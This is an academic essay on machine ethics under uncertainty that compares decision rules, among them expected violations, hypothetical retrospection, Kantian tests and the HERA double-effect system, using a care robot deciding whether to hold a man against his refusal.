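Rounding works well in the chair case. With *n* = 2 and no duty to prevent falls, holding scores 0.7 in version A, which rounds to 0 and ties with standing back. Expected value breaks the tie, and the robot holds him. In version B, holding scores 3.7, which rounds to 4, so the robot stands back. Any *n* between about 1.4 and 7.4 gives the same two answers, a much wider margin than 0.2.

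Rounding also helps when every option breaks a duty. A rule that always minimises the risk of a violation would accept any loss in exchange for a tiny reduction in that risk. Barrington's rule usually treats options with such similar risks as equal and chooses between them by expected value. It also always selects an option, unlike a planner that returns no policy when none meets its limits.

However, rounding brings back a kind of limit. With *n* = 2, expected violations below 1 round to 0, so the robot may take almost a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious injury if no other duty is at stake. Barrington says only that the context determines *n*. Rounding also brings back the problem of repetition, because each of 500 holds rounds to 0 although together they have an expected violation of 350, the equivalent of one serious injury and 50 bruises.

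Barrington proposes rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risks. But if *n* fell to 1 during the day, a hold would score 1 instead of 0, and the robot would stop holding people. Residents who stood up in the evening would be less safe because the robot had helped others in the morning.

A stranger consequence appears in Barrington's example of Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. Ronnie is pointing a revolver with 100 chambers, one of them loaded, at a woman called Amber. If the loaded chamber is in position, firing will kill her, but many other people will die if he doesn't fire. If any other chamber is in position, firing will only frighten her. If a 1 per cent risk of killing rounds to zero, Ronnie should fire, because he might save lives. Yet if he knew that the chamber was loaded, his duty would forbid firing, and if he knew that it was empty, he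 would have no reason to scare her.

Barrington accepts this result and argues that it isn't irrational for someone who believes in absolute duties. Ronnie's uncertainty is enough to remove the duty but still leaves the possible benefit. However, this also gives Ronnie a reason not to look in the chamber, since whatever he saw would stop him from firing. The same reasoning could give a care robot a reason to switch off its sensors, which nobody would want.

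Barrington also suggests training a system to follow such a rule by penalising it for taking unacceptable risks, even when things turn out well. For example, a system that prescribes a headache pill with a 50 per cent chance of killing the patient would get a penalty even if the pill cured the headache. This suits a robot that grips people, because a grip that seriously injures one person in 500 will usually look harmless. However, the trainer must already know the risk to set the penalty.

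### Deontology, or consequentialism about duties?

Tenenbaum would say that a robot that minimises expected violations isn't following a deontological theory. Multiplying by probability makes sense for someone who wants to maximise something, as an investor does with returns, but many deontologists don't think of duties this way. If lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect, it doesn't follow that a 10 per cent chance of saying something false expresses a tenth as much disrespect.

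Tenenbaum gives an example in which calculating expected violations seems to leave something out. Three people are drowning in one bay and three in another, and a man with a boat can reach only one group. He has a 98 per cent chance of reaching the right-hand bay in time and a 97 per cent chance of reaching the left. Tenenbaum thinks the man is permitted to flip a coin, to give each group a fair chance, but a robot that minimises expected violations must go to the right-hand bay because the chance of arriving in time is slightly higher there.

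Tarsney likewise thinks this kind of approach gives up most of what made deontology distinctive. The chair case partly supports him. In version A, with a duty to prevent falls, the expected violations of 4 and 1.2 are the original expected values with the signs reversed, so calling the harms violations doesn't change the choice.

Lazar, a deontologist, defends multiplication. He asks only that deontologists be able to compare the strength of the reasons for and against an action, and reduce each reason in proportion to its probability. Neither step assumes that only results matter. The man's refusal can have weight because he has a right to decide, even if holding him would do him only good. If a risk seems worse than its probability suggests, perhaps because taking it shows contempt for the victim, Lazar would increase the weight and still multiply it by the probability. He adds that if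 deontologists don't develop a decision theory, future AI agents will all be consequentialists.

Lazar (2017) rejects the rule of always choosing the highest total. In *Deontological Decision Theory and Agent-Centered Options*, he argues that people may sometimes favour their own interests even when another action would be morally better, and that this requires a different decision rule as well as different values. For example, a nurse may refuse to risk her back to save a patient from a bruise. A robot presumably has no such interests, so the correction matters less for it.

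Lazar also lets reasons be agent-relative, meaning they can have special force for one agent. The robot then has a stronger reason not to injure the man than to stop a careless nurse from injuring him. It won't break one of its own duties merely to prevent two similar breaches by other people. Most deontologists would want this, but a robot that minimised everyone's violations would break the duty.

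Agent-relative reasons don't stop the robot from breaking a duty now to avoid breaking others itself later. Suppose the man in version B will stand up ten times this afternoon and the robot has a duty to prevent falls. Standing back each time has an expected violation of 40. If strapping him into his chair after lunch has a weight of 30, ten times that of an unwanted touch, a robot that minimises the total for the afternoon will strap him in. Tarsney's principle of judging each choice separately would prevent this, since nobody is falling while he is still in his chair. But if the robot also rounds each hold down to zero, the same principle lets it make all 500, because it never considers them together.

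## Choosing the action that can be defended whatever happens

Any method that adds up violations needs a number for how much one kind counts relative to another, such as an unwanted touch relative to a serious injury. In *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a procedure that does not start from such a number. People facing a choice imagine each way things could turn out, look back from there, and ask whether they chose rightly given what they knew at the time. According to the procedure, they should pick an action that they could defend from every one of those viewpoints.

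Kolker and colleagues retell one of Hansson's examples, in which someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. She should toss the coin, because she can defend that choice whether she wins or loses. If she wins, she has nothing to regret. If she loses, she ends up with nothing, but she can still defend the toss because she had a good chance of the holiday. If she takes the apple, she will look back and see that she gave up an even chance of something far better.

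Expected utility requires someone to say how many apples a holiday is worth. It is hard to see what that number could be, since an offer of 1,001 apples is not obviously more tempting than an offer of 1,000 or even 100. Retrospection requires only the judgement that the holiday is far better than the apples. This makes it attractive for care robots, because few people could say how many bruises are as bad as being held against one's will.

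### Looking back with the knowledge one had

Hansson thinks regret is a poor guide to decisions, though people often appeal to it when they say "don't do that, you'll regret it". Someone who turns down a risky investment may regret it when the company booms, and still have been right to turn it down. The opposite mistake is to approve of a decision because it turned out well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk gives the example of a bridge that has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing under a heavy load. Sending the load across without reinforcing the bridge is the wrong decision even if the bridge holds.

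A person using hypothetical retrospection therefore judges a choice by the information and moral values they had when making it. Looking back from one outcome, they may also point to the others. Suppose a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building and no fire breaks out. He can defend the purchase by pointing to the fires that might have happened. If there is a fire, he may wish he had bought sprinklers as well, but he can defend not buying them because a fire was unlikely and he needed the money for other things.

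Hansson objects that people stop believing in expected utility after an accident. Companies seldom say that a fatal accident was an acceptable part of maximising total utility. Instead, they admit that they should have done more, or they blame somebody else. I don't think this is strong evidence, because a company's lawyers would advise against calling the accident acceptable even if it were true. The simpler version of the point is more persuasive: a risk manager should "make a decision that you can defend also if an accident happens".

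Nobody can examine every possible future, so Hansson suggests looking, for each action, for the future in which it would be hardest to defend. Sometimes no action is defensible in all of them. Let f(a, v) be the degree to which action *a* violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint *v*, with 0 for no violation. Hansson would then choose the action with the smallest worst case:

choose *a* to minimise max f(a, v) over all viewpoints *v*

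The degree f already accounts for how probable each outcome seemed, so a remote chance of disaster does not automatically rule out an action.

In version A of the chair case, the hardest outcome to defend is a serious fall after the robot has stood back, because holding the man would have cut his risk of serious harm from 4 per cent to 0.7 per cent. A bruise from the grip is much easier to defend. In version B, standing back can be defended because a competent man told the robot to keep away. If the robot held him, it lacks that defence even if he came to no harm. These verdicts seem right, but a person had to make each one, and a programmer needs a rule for reaching them.

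Hansson considers the objection that imagining the future adds nothing, since the procedure uses only present knowledge and present values. He answers that imagining a concrete accident makes people think more seriously about who is exposing whom to which risks. That may well be true of people, but a program gets no such benefit. The reason Kolker and colleagues give for using the procedure in a machine is that it produces a justification along with a choice.

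### Arguments that attack each other

Their 2023 program builds one argument for each possible outcome of each action. The argument always has the same form: in the initial situation, it was acceptable to do this, with these consequences at this probability. The program then compares the outcomes of different actions in pairs. An argument for outcome X attacks an argument for outcome Y if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

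- Did Y violate a moral principle that X did not?
- Was the action that led to Y more likely beforehand to violate that principle than the action that led to X?

Under a theory based on value, the first question is whether Y turned out worse than X, and the second is whether the action that led to Y also had an expected value no higher than that of the action that led to X.

The regret is justified only if the answer to the second question is also yes. Suppose the robot holds the man and bruises him. Standing back might have left him unhurt, so the answer to the first question is yes. But holding him had the better expected value (−1.2 against −4), so the answer to the second is no and the attack fails. If the robot instead stands back and the man falls, both answers are yes and the attack succeeds.

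The program chooses an action whose possible outcomes are all unattacked. If there is none, it adds up the probabilities of each action's unattacked outcomes and chooses the action with the highest total. This is the same as choosing the action least likely to end in justified regret.

When a single theory measures all value on one scale, the procedure always selects the action with the highest expected value, unless actions tie. Because of the second question, no outcome of that action can be attacked, while every other action has at least one outcome that can. So retrospection changes a decision only when there are several theories, or several kinds of value that can't be measured on one scale.

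### The library

Kolker and colleagues imagine a student who logs on to a library system to revise the night before a test. The system has data showing that all the other students borrowed the same book, and it has to decide whether to use that data to recommend the book.

If the library recommends the book, there is a 0.6 chance that the student uses it. With the book he has a 0.7 chance of passing, and without it 0.3. There is also a 0.05 chance that the other students find out about the use of their data. His overall chance of passing is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 if the library recommends the book and 0.3 if it doesn't. The program ran with five sets of values:

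| What matters | Recommend | Ignore | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| The same, and discovery is worth −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| The same, but discovery is worth −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |
| Discovery is immeasurably worse than failing | No single number | No single number | Ignore |
| Passing is worth 1, and misusing data is forbidden | 0 acceptable | 0.3 acceptable | Ignore |

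The first three rows show expected values, which determine the choices because there is only one theory and one scale. The procedure can also be as sensitive to a single number as any other procedure. The choice changes when the harm assigned to discovery exceeds 4.8, and nobody knows whether that value should be 4 or 5.

The fourth row uses what Kolker and colleagues call utility classes. Any difference in a higher class outweighs every difference in a lower one, as with holidays and apples. This removes the need to choose between 4 and 5, but it means accepting that no improvement in the student's chances could ever matter as much as discovery.

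In the last row, two theories conflict. Every outcome of recommending the book misuses data, so the duty-based theory attacks all of them. If the library ignores the book, the student fails with a probability of 0.7, and the value-based theory attacks that outcome, leaving a score of 0.3 for ignoring the book. The paper's pseudocode would give a score of 1 instead, because it cancels two attacks that run in opposite directions between the same pair of outcomes, which removes every attack on ignoring the book. The choice is to ignore the book in both cases.

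The five runs show that the program does what its designers intended. They provide little evidence that its choices are good, because the library's dilemma has no agreed answer to compare them with.

### Plans with several steps

Unlike the library, which makes one decision, a care robot makes a series of them. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) extends the procedure to Markov decision processes in which the robot evaluates what happens under several moral theories. It may add up utilities under one theory and record broken duties under another. The robot may also have a morally neutral goal to reach as efficiently as possible, such as getting a trolley to the right ward.

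The designer ranks the theories, and two or more may share a rank. A higher-ranked theory can block an attack that comes from a lower-ranked one. The planner then gives each plan π a non-acceptability score:

N(π) = Σ P(h) × (number of attacks on *h*)

Here *h* is a history, one complete way the plan could unfold, and a lower score is better. The planner first collects candidate plans using a search based on Multi-Objective AO*, an algorithm for planning with several objectives. Retrospection then compares the plans' histories and selects the plan with the lowest score. Some plan always has the lowest score, so this method always gives the robot a plan, whereas a constrained planner may not.

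The test case, which machine ethicists had already discussed, is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. It suits the planner because the theories disagree about it and a sensible plan may have more than one step. A small version with invented numbers shows how much the choice depends on the ranking.

Suppose a diabetic man has lost his insulin, and his carer could take some from a neighbour who is out. If the carer searches for the lost insulin first, the chance of finding it is 70 per cent. If the search fails, the neighbour's insulin will still save the man 999 times in 1,000. Without any insulin he dies. Under one moral theory, only saving his life matters, and under the other, only not stealing. Each consideration counts at most once in any possible course of events.

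| Plan | Chance of theft | Chance of death | Score, equal ranks | Score, life first | Score, property first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the neighbour's insulin at once | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Search, and take it only if the search fails | 0.3 | 0.0003 | 0.3003 | 0.0003 | 0.3 |
| Search, and never take it | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The carer steals at once if life ranks above property and never steals if property ranks above life. Surprisingly, the carer also never steals when the two rank equally, and the man dies three times in ten. The middle plan would avoid most thefts and almost every death, but it loses by 0.0003.

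The middle plan is not the best choice under any of the three rankings. If life ranks first, avoiding a 70 per cent chance of theft cannot make up for a 0.03 per cent chance of death. A rule that minimised expected violation would choose the middle plan for any weight on death between just over 1 and about 2,300 times the weight on theft. Ranking the theories spares the designer from choosing a weight, but it also rules out this compromise.

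### The man in the chair again

In the chair case, the two theories are expected value and a duty to respect a refusal. Each theory again counts at most once per outcome.

| Ranking | Version | Stand back | Hold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | A | 0.04 | 0 | Hold |
| Equal | B | 0.04 | 1 | Stand back |
| Expected value first | A | 0.04 | 0 | Hold |
| Expected value first | B | 0.04 | 0 | Hold |
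| Refusal first | A | 0.04 | 0 | Hold |
| Refusal first | B | 0 | 1 | Stand back |

In version A, no action violates the refusal theory. The only justified regret is over a serious fall after standing back, which has a probability of 0.04. In version B, every outcome of holding him violates his refusal, so holding him scores 1 when the ranks are equal.

If expected value ranks first, it blocks the attacks based on his refusal, because holding him has the better expected value, and the robot holds him against his will. This works only if the higher-ranked theory compares the two actions by what could be expected before the outcome was known. If it could block an attack only when it valued the two outcomes differently, it could not block one where he would have been unhurt either way. That attack would then succeed, and the robot would stand back.

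With equal ranks, the method arguably handles this case better than its rivals. Minimising expected violation gave the same answers, but by a margin of 0.2 that depended on an invented weight. Here the margin is 0.96, and the refusal needs no weight. The method also settles the case that a 1 per cent risk limit could not, in which offering an arm respects his refusal but leaves a 2 per cent risk of a serious fall. Offering an arm has the lowest score, at 0.02, compared with 0.04 for standing back and 1 for holding him, so the robot offers its arm.

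If he falls after refusing help, the robot's record also contains an explanation his family could follow. They can object that holding him would have prevented the fall, and the answer in the record is that holding him was certain to override his refusal. Kolker and colleagues point out that people argue about past decisions in much the same way.

The published formula counts attacks, though, while the explanation beside it describes a probability for each moral theory. If the attack from each rival outcome counts separately, the serious fall after standing back in version A receives two attacks, from the outcomes in which holding leaves him unhurt or only bruised, so standing back scores 0.08. In version B, both outcomes of standing back attack every outcome of holding, so holding scores 2. The robot still holds him in version A and stands back in version B.

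But the number of attacks depends on how finely the designer divides the outcomes. If the designer listed bruises on 50 parts of the arm as separate outcomes, the fall would receive 51 attacks. Standing back would then score 0.04 × 51 = 2.04, compared with 2 for seizing the man, so the robot would seize him even though he had told it not to and neither he nor his risks had changed. Designers should avoid this by counting each theory once per outcome.

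### How often, not how badly

The score measures how often someone could justly regret the choice, not how much there would be to regret. If a serious fall were certain to kill the man, standing back in version B would still score 0.04. If his chance of a fatal fall were 99 per cent, standing back would score 0.99, and the robot would still do it because holding scores 1. With equal ranks, a clear refusal therefore works almost like an absolute duty. Some people would welcome that for a competent man, but it results from how the score is calculated, and the designer may never have chosen it.

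The problem is easier to see when the robot is unsure whether he refused. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that he said no. Holding him scores 0.05 and standing back scores 0.04, so the robot stands back. It has treated a 5 per cent chance of an unwanted touch as worse than a 4 per cent chance of a broken hip. So the method does weigh the two harms against each other, and it gives them equal weight.

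When no action is fully acceptable, Hansson's own rule is to compare how serious the worst violations are, whereas the program compares how probable violations are. Under his rule, a robot could hold a man who might have muttered "no" if leaving him to fall would be the more serious wrong. However, somebody has to decide how serious each violation is. A designer could multiply each attack by the seriousness of the violation before adding up the score, but the result would be close to expected violation and would bring back the problems with choosing weights that retrospection was meant to avoid.

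Oddly, adding up attacks from every rival also means that an option the robot rejects can change its choice between the others. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that the man refused. Holding him scores 0.03 and standing back 0.04, so it holds him. Now suppose it could also strap him into his chair, which would prevent every injury but certainly override his wishes. Strapping him in has the best expected value, so it attacks every outcome in which the grip hurts him. These outcomes have a total probability of 0.107, which raises the score for holding to 0.137. Strapping him in scores 1, so the robot now stands back.

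Hansson argues that all such judgements are comparative, because choosing one action always means choosing it over another. That is fair, but the option of tying the man down does not make a bruise regrettable. A designer could discard seriously wrongful options before the comparison starts, but would need a separate rule to identify them. Cancelling opposing attacks, as the 2023 pseudocode does, would also solve this case.

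### What the program takes for granted

Kolker and colleagues are open about the limits of the 2023 program. Some are easier to fix than others.

- **Someone has to supply the outcomes.** The program receives a finished list of what might happen. The 2025 planner generates histories itself, but from a model that someone still has to build.
- **Probabilities may be rough.** The program accepts words as well as numbers, using a scale on which "almost certainly not" means 7 per cent, give or take 5. That is convenient, but the man's 4 per cent chance of a serious fall and his 10 per cent chance of a bruise would get the same description.
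- **The values of outcomes are certain.** A bruise may matter far more to a man who takes blood thinners, and the program has no way to represent doubt about that. A designer could treat his state of health as another uncertain event, with its own branches.
- **A higher class of value wins at any probability.** The program would give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a minute chance of a holiday. Kolker and colleagues accept that expected utility must have some role here. Ignoring very small chances would help, but it would bring back a threshold.
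- **Theories may not combine well.** Kolker and colleagues warn that incompatible theories can produce a choice that is the worst of both worlds. Ranking the theories reduces this risk, and as the insulin example shows, it can also rule out a reasonable compromise.
- **Acting and not acting count alike.** The program treats ignoring the book as an action, and judges it in the same way as recommending it.

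They also leave open how to treat harm that a later event repairs. If a robot frightens a man by grabbing him and then calms him down, Hansson would say there is still something to regret, since he wants the evaluation to cover the whole course of events and not just the outcome. The program's bans work this way, because a forbidden event anywhere in a branch counts as a violation. But the program records only whether a branch contains a violation. Once the robot has held the man against his will in the morning, every plan for the day contains one, so the duty no longer gives the robot a reason not to hold him again in the afternoon. The designer would have to count violations or start a new record after each one.

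Computing time may be the hardest limit to overcome, because the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Holding the man has four possible outcomes, so a plan to hold him ten times has 4¹⁰ histories, or more than a million, and the planner must compare them with those of every rival plan. Merging histories that differ only in the order of events would cut the number to 286. This works if the order makes no moral difference, but the order probably matters if he is bruised the first time and asks the robot to stop.

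## Testing the robot's reasons instead of grading its duties

Kolker and colleagues' planner compares possible histories each time the robot chooses a plan. John Hooker, an operations researcher, and Tae Wan Kim, an ethicist, instead propose that the designer test each rule before putting it into the robot. They also reject the idea that duties come in degrees.

A carer might grip a man's arm to keep him from falling or to keep him from leaving the building. Both grips could carry the same chance of a bruise, so a method that scores only outcomes might score them the same. Hooker and Kim, who develop ideas from Immanuel Kant, hold that whether the grip is right depends on the reasons for it.

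### Rules that include their reasons

Hooker and Kim call an action together with its reasons an action plan, written

C ⇒ A

A plan has the form "if reasons C hold, do A". A care robot might have the plan "if a man is about to fall and holding him would keep him up, hold him". The list of reasons has to be complete, so that the agent acts whenever they all hold.

The reasons also have to be as general as the agent's real thinking. Suppose an ambulance driver uses his siren to get to a meeting with his boss on time. He could describe this as a rule about bosses and heavy traffic, which would hardly ever apply. But if he would also use the siren to collect his children, his real reason is that he is in a hurry, so the test should apply to that reason.

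The tests are based on the premise that reasons that justify an action for one agent justify it for every agent to whom they apply. For now, Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the agent, so the tests check whether the programmer could consistently adopt the robot's rule.

Their generalisation test asks whether the plan would still make sense if everyone adopted it. Agent *a*'s plan passes only if

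◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

- C(a) ∧ A(a) means that the agent's reasons hold and the agent acts on them.
- ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)) means that everyone has the same plan.
- P means that all this is physically possible at once.
- ◇ means that the agent can rationally believe it. Its counterpart □ means that rationality requires the agent to believe it.

A man who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it fails the test. If everyone with those reasons stole watches, shops would lock the watches up and he could no longer get away with it. A robot that calls a pill a sweet because lying is convenient would fail too, since residents would stop believing robots if they all did this. A robot that holds people who are about to fall passes, because its grip works just as well when every robot does the same.

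### Interfering with someone's plans

The chair case therefore turns on the autonomy principle, which forbids interfering with another agent's ethical action plan. If the agent's plan is C₁ ⇒ A₁ and the other person's is C₂ ⇒ A₂, a violation requires two things:

- □P(C₁ ∧ C₂): the agent has to accept that both sets of reasons could hold at once.
- □(A₁ interferes with A₂): the agent has to accept that the first action interferes with the second.

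Suppose a woman plans to cross the road to a bus stop if no cars are coming. A passer-by who drags her back from an empty road violates her autonomy. But if a car is coming that she hasn't noticed, he can pull her out of its path without violating her autonomy. He acts because a car is coming, and she plans to cross only if none is. Their reasons cannot both hold, so their plans never conflict, even though he uses force. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) gives the example of a robot companion that first shouts a warning and then pulls its owner clear.

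Informed consent works in a similar way. If a patient agrees to surgery by a robot, knowing that complications are possible, his plan to travel next month becomes "if there are no complications, travel". If a complication then keeps him at home, it does not violate his autonomy, provided he understood the risk and had a realistic alternative to agreeing.

This account of consent is attractive because nobody has to decide how much physical harm a refusal outweighs. However, it protects a person's plans rather than her wishes, so Hooker and Kim would let a robot report a patient who refuses her medicine. The answer changes if the medicine prevents disorientation, the staff keep disoriented patients indoors, and she has a coherent plan to go out despite the risk. The robot may then report her refusal only if she agreed to the policy of keeping disoriented patients indoors when she moved in.

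A wish can be rather hard to distinguish from a plan. The man in version B may merely wish that nobody would touch him, or he may plan to stand up unaided, and a grip interferes only with the plan. But if "stand up unaided" is a plan, "skip my pill without the nurse finding out" looks like one too, and Hooker and Kim would need to explain how the two cases differ.

If the man does plan to stand unaided, their theory gives sensible answers. Among plans that pass both tests, the agent must choose one that it can rationally believe has the highest expected utility. In version A, the man plans only to get to his feet, so holding him and standing back both pass. The robot holds him because that has an expected utility of −1.2, compared with −4 for standing back. In version B, holding him would interfere with his plan, so the robot stands back.

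The designer can apply the tests only to a robot that follows explicit rules. Many robots rely on neural networks, so their rule would be something like "if the network indicates a grip, grip". Hooker and Kim acknowledge that it could be hard to work out what would happen if everyone followed such a rule.

### Harm as a side effect and harm as a means

Reasons also matter in the principle of double effect, which permits some harm as a side effect of doing good but never as the means. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe software that applies this principle and several others. HERA represents a situation as a causal agency model, which contains:

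- yes/no variables for actions and their consequences;
- equations for what causes what;
- a whole number for how good or bad each action and consequence is; and
- a list of what the agent intends by each action.

One event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. The program checks this by switching the first event off in the model and recalculating the rest. An action is permissible under double effect if it meets five conditions:

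1. The action itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends some good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones.

In one of the paper's examples, an eldercare robot wants Mr Smith to exercise, so it tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. This is a lie. The model's equations form a chain:

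lie → false belief → motivation → exercise → health

The false belief scores −1 and health scores 5, so a robot that maximised the total would lie. But if the program switches off the false belief, Mr Smith neither exercises nor becomes healthy. The false belief is therefore a means to his health, so condition 4 forbids the lie.

In the chair case, the grip both bruises the man and keeps him upright. If the program switches off the bruise, he still stays upright, so the bruise is a side effect and the robot may hold him. A robot that squeezed his shoulder until the pain made him sit down would be using harm as a means, even if it left the same bruise.

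The man's refusal is harder to represent. If the designer gives "hold him against his will" a negative score as an action, condition 1 forbids it, however likely he is to fall. If the designer instead scores "his refusal is overridden" as a bad consequence of holding him, it counts as a side effect, and the robot may hold him as long as the total is positive. Lindner and colleagues allow a similar choice between scoring a lie and scoring the false belief it causes. In their example, the robot must not lie either way, but here the choice decides whether the robot may hold the man.

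HERA's ordinary models contain no probabilities. To represent doubt about values, Lindner and colleagues give the robot several models, each with a probability, and add up the probabilities of the models in which an action is permissible. They leave doubt about causes to future work.

The obvious extension would give a strange result. In 96 per cent of cases, the man would have avoided a serious fall without help, so the grip does no good and fails condition 5. The robot's confidence that it may hold him could then be no higher than 4 per cent. By the same reasoning, hardly anyone should wear a seat belt. A designer could count a lower risk as a good consequence in itself, but would then have to decide how good it is.

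### Using people merely as means

Kant also held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, but always at the same time as an end. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, turned this into a test that HERA can run:

- An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals benefits them and none of its goals harms them.
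- On the first reading, an action treats a person as a means if they are affected by something that helps bring about a goal.
- On the second reading, it does so if any direct consequence of the action affects them.
- An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also someone it treats as an end.

The test can forbid an action that harms nobody. If Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia, he uses Alice merely as a means, although all three may be happy. The same gift would be permissible if Alice's happiness were also one of his goals. But the test lets Bob have his leg amputated to save his life, which double effect, strictly applied, forbids because the amputation is a harmful means.

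A robot would pass this test if it held a man to keep him safe, but not if it held him solely to spare the care home a lawsuit. Outcome scores don't capture this difference. But a designer could add "the man is safe" to the robot's goal file without changing anything the robot does. The distinction means little unless the goal affects the robot's choices, for example by making it let go once the grip no longer helps him.

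The test also gives no weight to a person's refusal. In version B, keeping the man upright still benefits him, so the robot counts as treating him as an end and may hold him against his will. By the same reasoning, a surgical robot could amputate an unwilling patient's leg to save his life. Most Kantians would object, and a designer would need to add Hooker and Kim's autonomy principle or a similar one.

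The test also does not require anyone to help. If Alice is drowning and Bob walks past, he does not use her as a means. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a rule that the agent chooses, from the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. With this rule, the robot would hold the man in both versions.

### Universal laws by computer

Other researchers have automated Kant's requirement that one act only on principles that everyone could follow. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) expresses this requirement in a deontic logic whose basic statement is "A is obligatory in context B". The theorem prover Isabelle then searches for proofs and counterexamples.

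*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) tests an action together with its purpose. Suppose Karli falsely promises to repay Jan because she wants money to travel. The logic replaces the names with variables, which gives the universal law "everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to somebody". Karli's action is permissible only if it would still get her the money in a world with that law. It fails this test because Jan would no longer believe her.

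Unlike a simple ban on harm, Olson's approach does not forbid a surgeon to cut into a willing patient. It needs facts about how the world works but no list of forbidden acts. Olson shows how it handles three cases from Kantian ethics.

However, Olson leaves the circumstances out of the principle so that people can't tailor it until it passes. In the chair case, the principle is "hold the man to keep him safe" in both versions. Holding would still keep people safe if everyone did it, so the principle passes even when he has refused, unless the designer makes the refusal part of the action's description. Hooker and Kim do include circumstances, but then someone has to judge whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

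Olson's working definition of a cause also doesn't allow for risk. Under this definition, holding the man causes him to stay up only if he stays up every time the robot holds him, so a grip that fails once in 200 times doesn't count as a cause. Olson plans to adopt a more sophisticated account of causation.

### What the robot may believe

In Hooker and Kim's theory, risk affects an agent's duties through what the agent can rationally believe. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) gives the example of a pedestrian who runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. If the driver doesn't brake, he is certain to kill or seriously injure her, which would interfere with her plans. If he brakes, the second car may hit him, but he can rationally believe that a crash is avoidable, "even if this is improbable". Braking therefore violates nobody's autonomy,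 and he must brake.

Taken literally, this is almost as lenient as forbidding only actions that are certain to injure. The requirement to maximise expected utility would rule out a reckless grip if a better action were available. But the driver has only one permissible plan left, so he would have to brake even if braking had a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone on a bus behind him.

In version B, suppose the man's plan is "if I'm not going to fall, I'll stand up unaided". The rule "if he is going to fall, hold him" doesn't conflict with this plan, just as the passer-by's plan didn't conflict with the woman's. But the robot has only a probability that the man will fall, whereas the passer-by could see the car.

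If the man has a 4 per cent chance of falling, it is rational to believe that he will stand up safely. A robot that holds him anyway is following the rule "if he has a 4 per cent chance of falling, hold him", which also applies when he would have been fine, so the robot violates his autonomy. If the chance is 99 per cent, it is rational to believe that he will fall. The condition in his own plan isn't met, so the robot may hold him.

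That answer requires a stricter standard of belief than the braking example. If a remote possibility is enough, as it was for the driver, holding the man would violate his autonomy even at a 99 per cent chance of a fall, because he might still stand up safely. The answer also depends on his plan. If he has decided to stand up unaided despite the risk of falling, holding him would interfere with that plan at either probability.

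### Has the risk limit come back?

If the robot may hold the man when his risk of a serious fall is 99 per cent but not when it is 4 per cent, the answer must change at some level of risk in between. That level looks like a risk limit, and it has a similar problem with repetition. If 100 residents stand up, each with a 4 per cent risk, it seems rational to believe that any given resident will be safe, yet at least one will almost certainly have a serious fall.

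Hooker and Kim's principle of joint autonomy partly addresses the injuries a robot causes. Someone who throws a bomb into a crowd may not know whose plans he will interfere with, but he has to believe he will interfere with somebody's. Similarly, a robot that holds every resident of a care home is almost certain to injure someone seriously before long, so holding everyone would violate the residents' joint autonomy unless they had agreed to the risk. Kim and colleagues compare this consent to that of volunteers in a drug trial, who know the drug may make them ill. A care home should therefore ask residents when they arrive whether they want the robot to hold them.

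The best reply to the wider objection is that a risk limit sets how much danger is acceptable, whereas a threshold for belief determines when the robot concludes that the man is going to fall. That conclusion matters only because he made falling a condition of his plan. Evidence about his balance can change it, but the care home's convenience can't. He can also replace the engineers' threshold with his own by telling the robot, "Catch me if I'm more likely to fall than not."

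This reply works well for someone who has given such an instruction. For everyone else, the designer still has to decide how sure the robot must be before it acts, which seems to depend on what is at stake. Most people would accept a 4 per cent chance of being wrong about whether a cup of tea contains sugar, but not about whether a syringe contains the right drug. If the robot needs less evidence to act when a fall could kill the man than when it could only bruise him, the designer is again weighing the harm of a fall against the wrong of an unwanted grip.

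## Harm caused, harm allowed and the person's refusal

To weigh the harm of a fall against the wrong of holding someone who doesn't want to be held, a designer must first decide that a robot does wrong by letting a person fall. Without a duty to prevent falls, a robot that minimises expected violations will never hold anyone, because letting someone fall violates no duty. Ordinary morality usually treats harming someone as worse than failing to help, but it developed for people, whereas a care robot exists to help.

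### Doing and allowing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a pair of cases by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thinks that Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. If he is right, a broken hip from the robot's grip should count the same as one from a fall it allowed.

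Shelly Kagan replies that a factor can matter in some cases without mattering in all of them, so one pair of cases proves little. Warren Quinn thinks the distinction between causing and allowing harm concerns how much it takes to justify an act. The police need less justification than a neighbour to enter someone's home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a neighbour. On this view, Smith and Jones may be equally bad because neither has any justification. A care robot usually has some justification for gripping a person, and the dispute is over how strong that justification must be.

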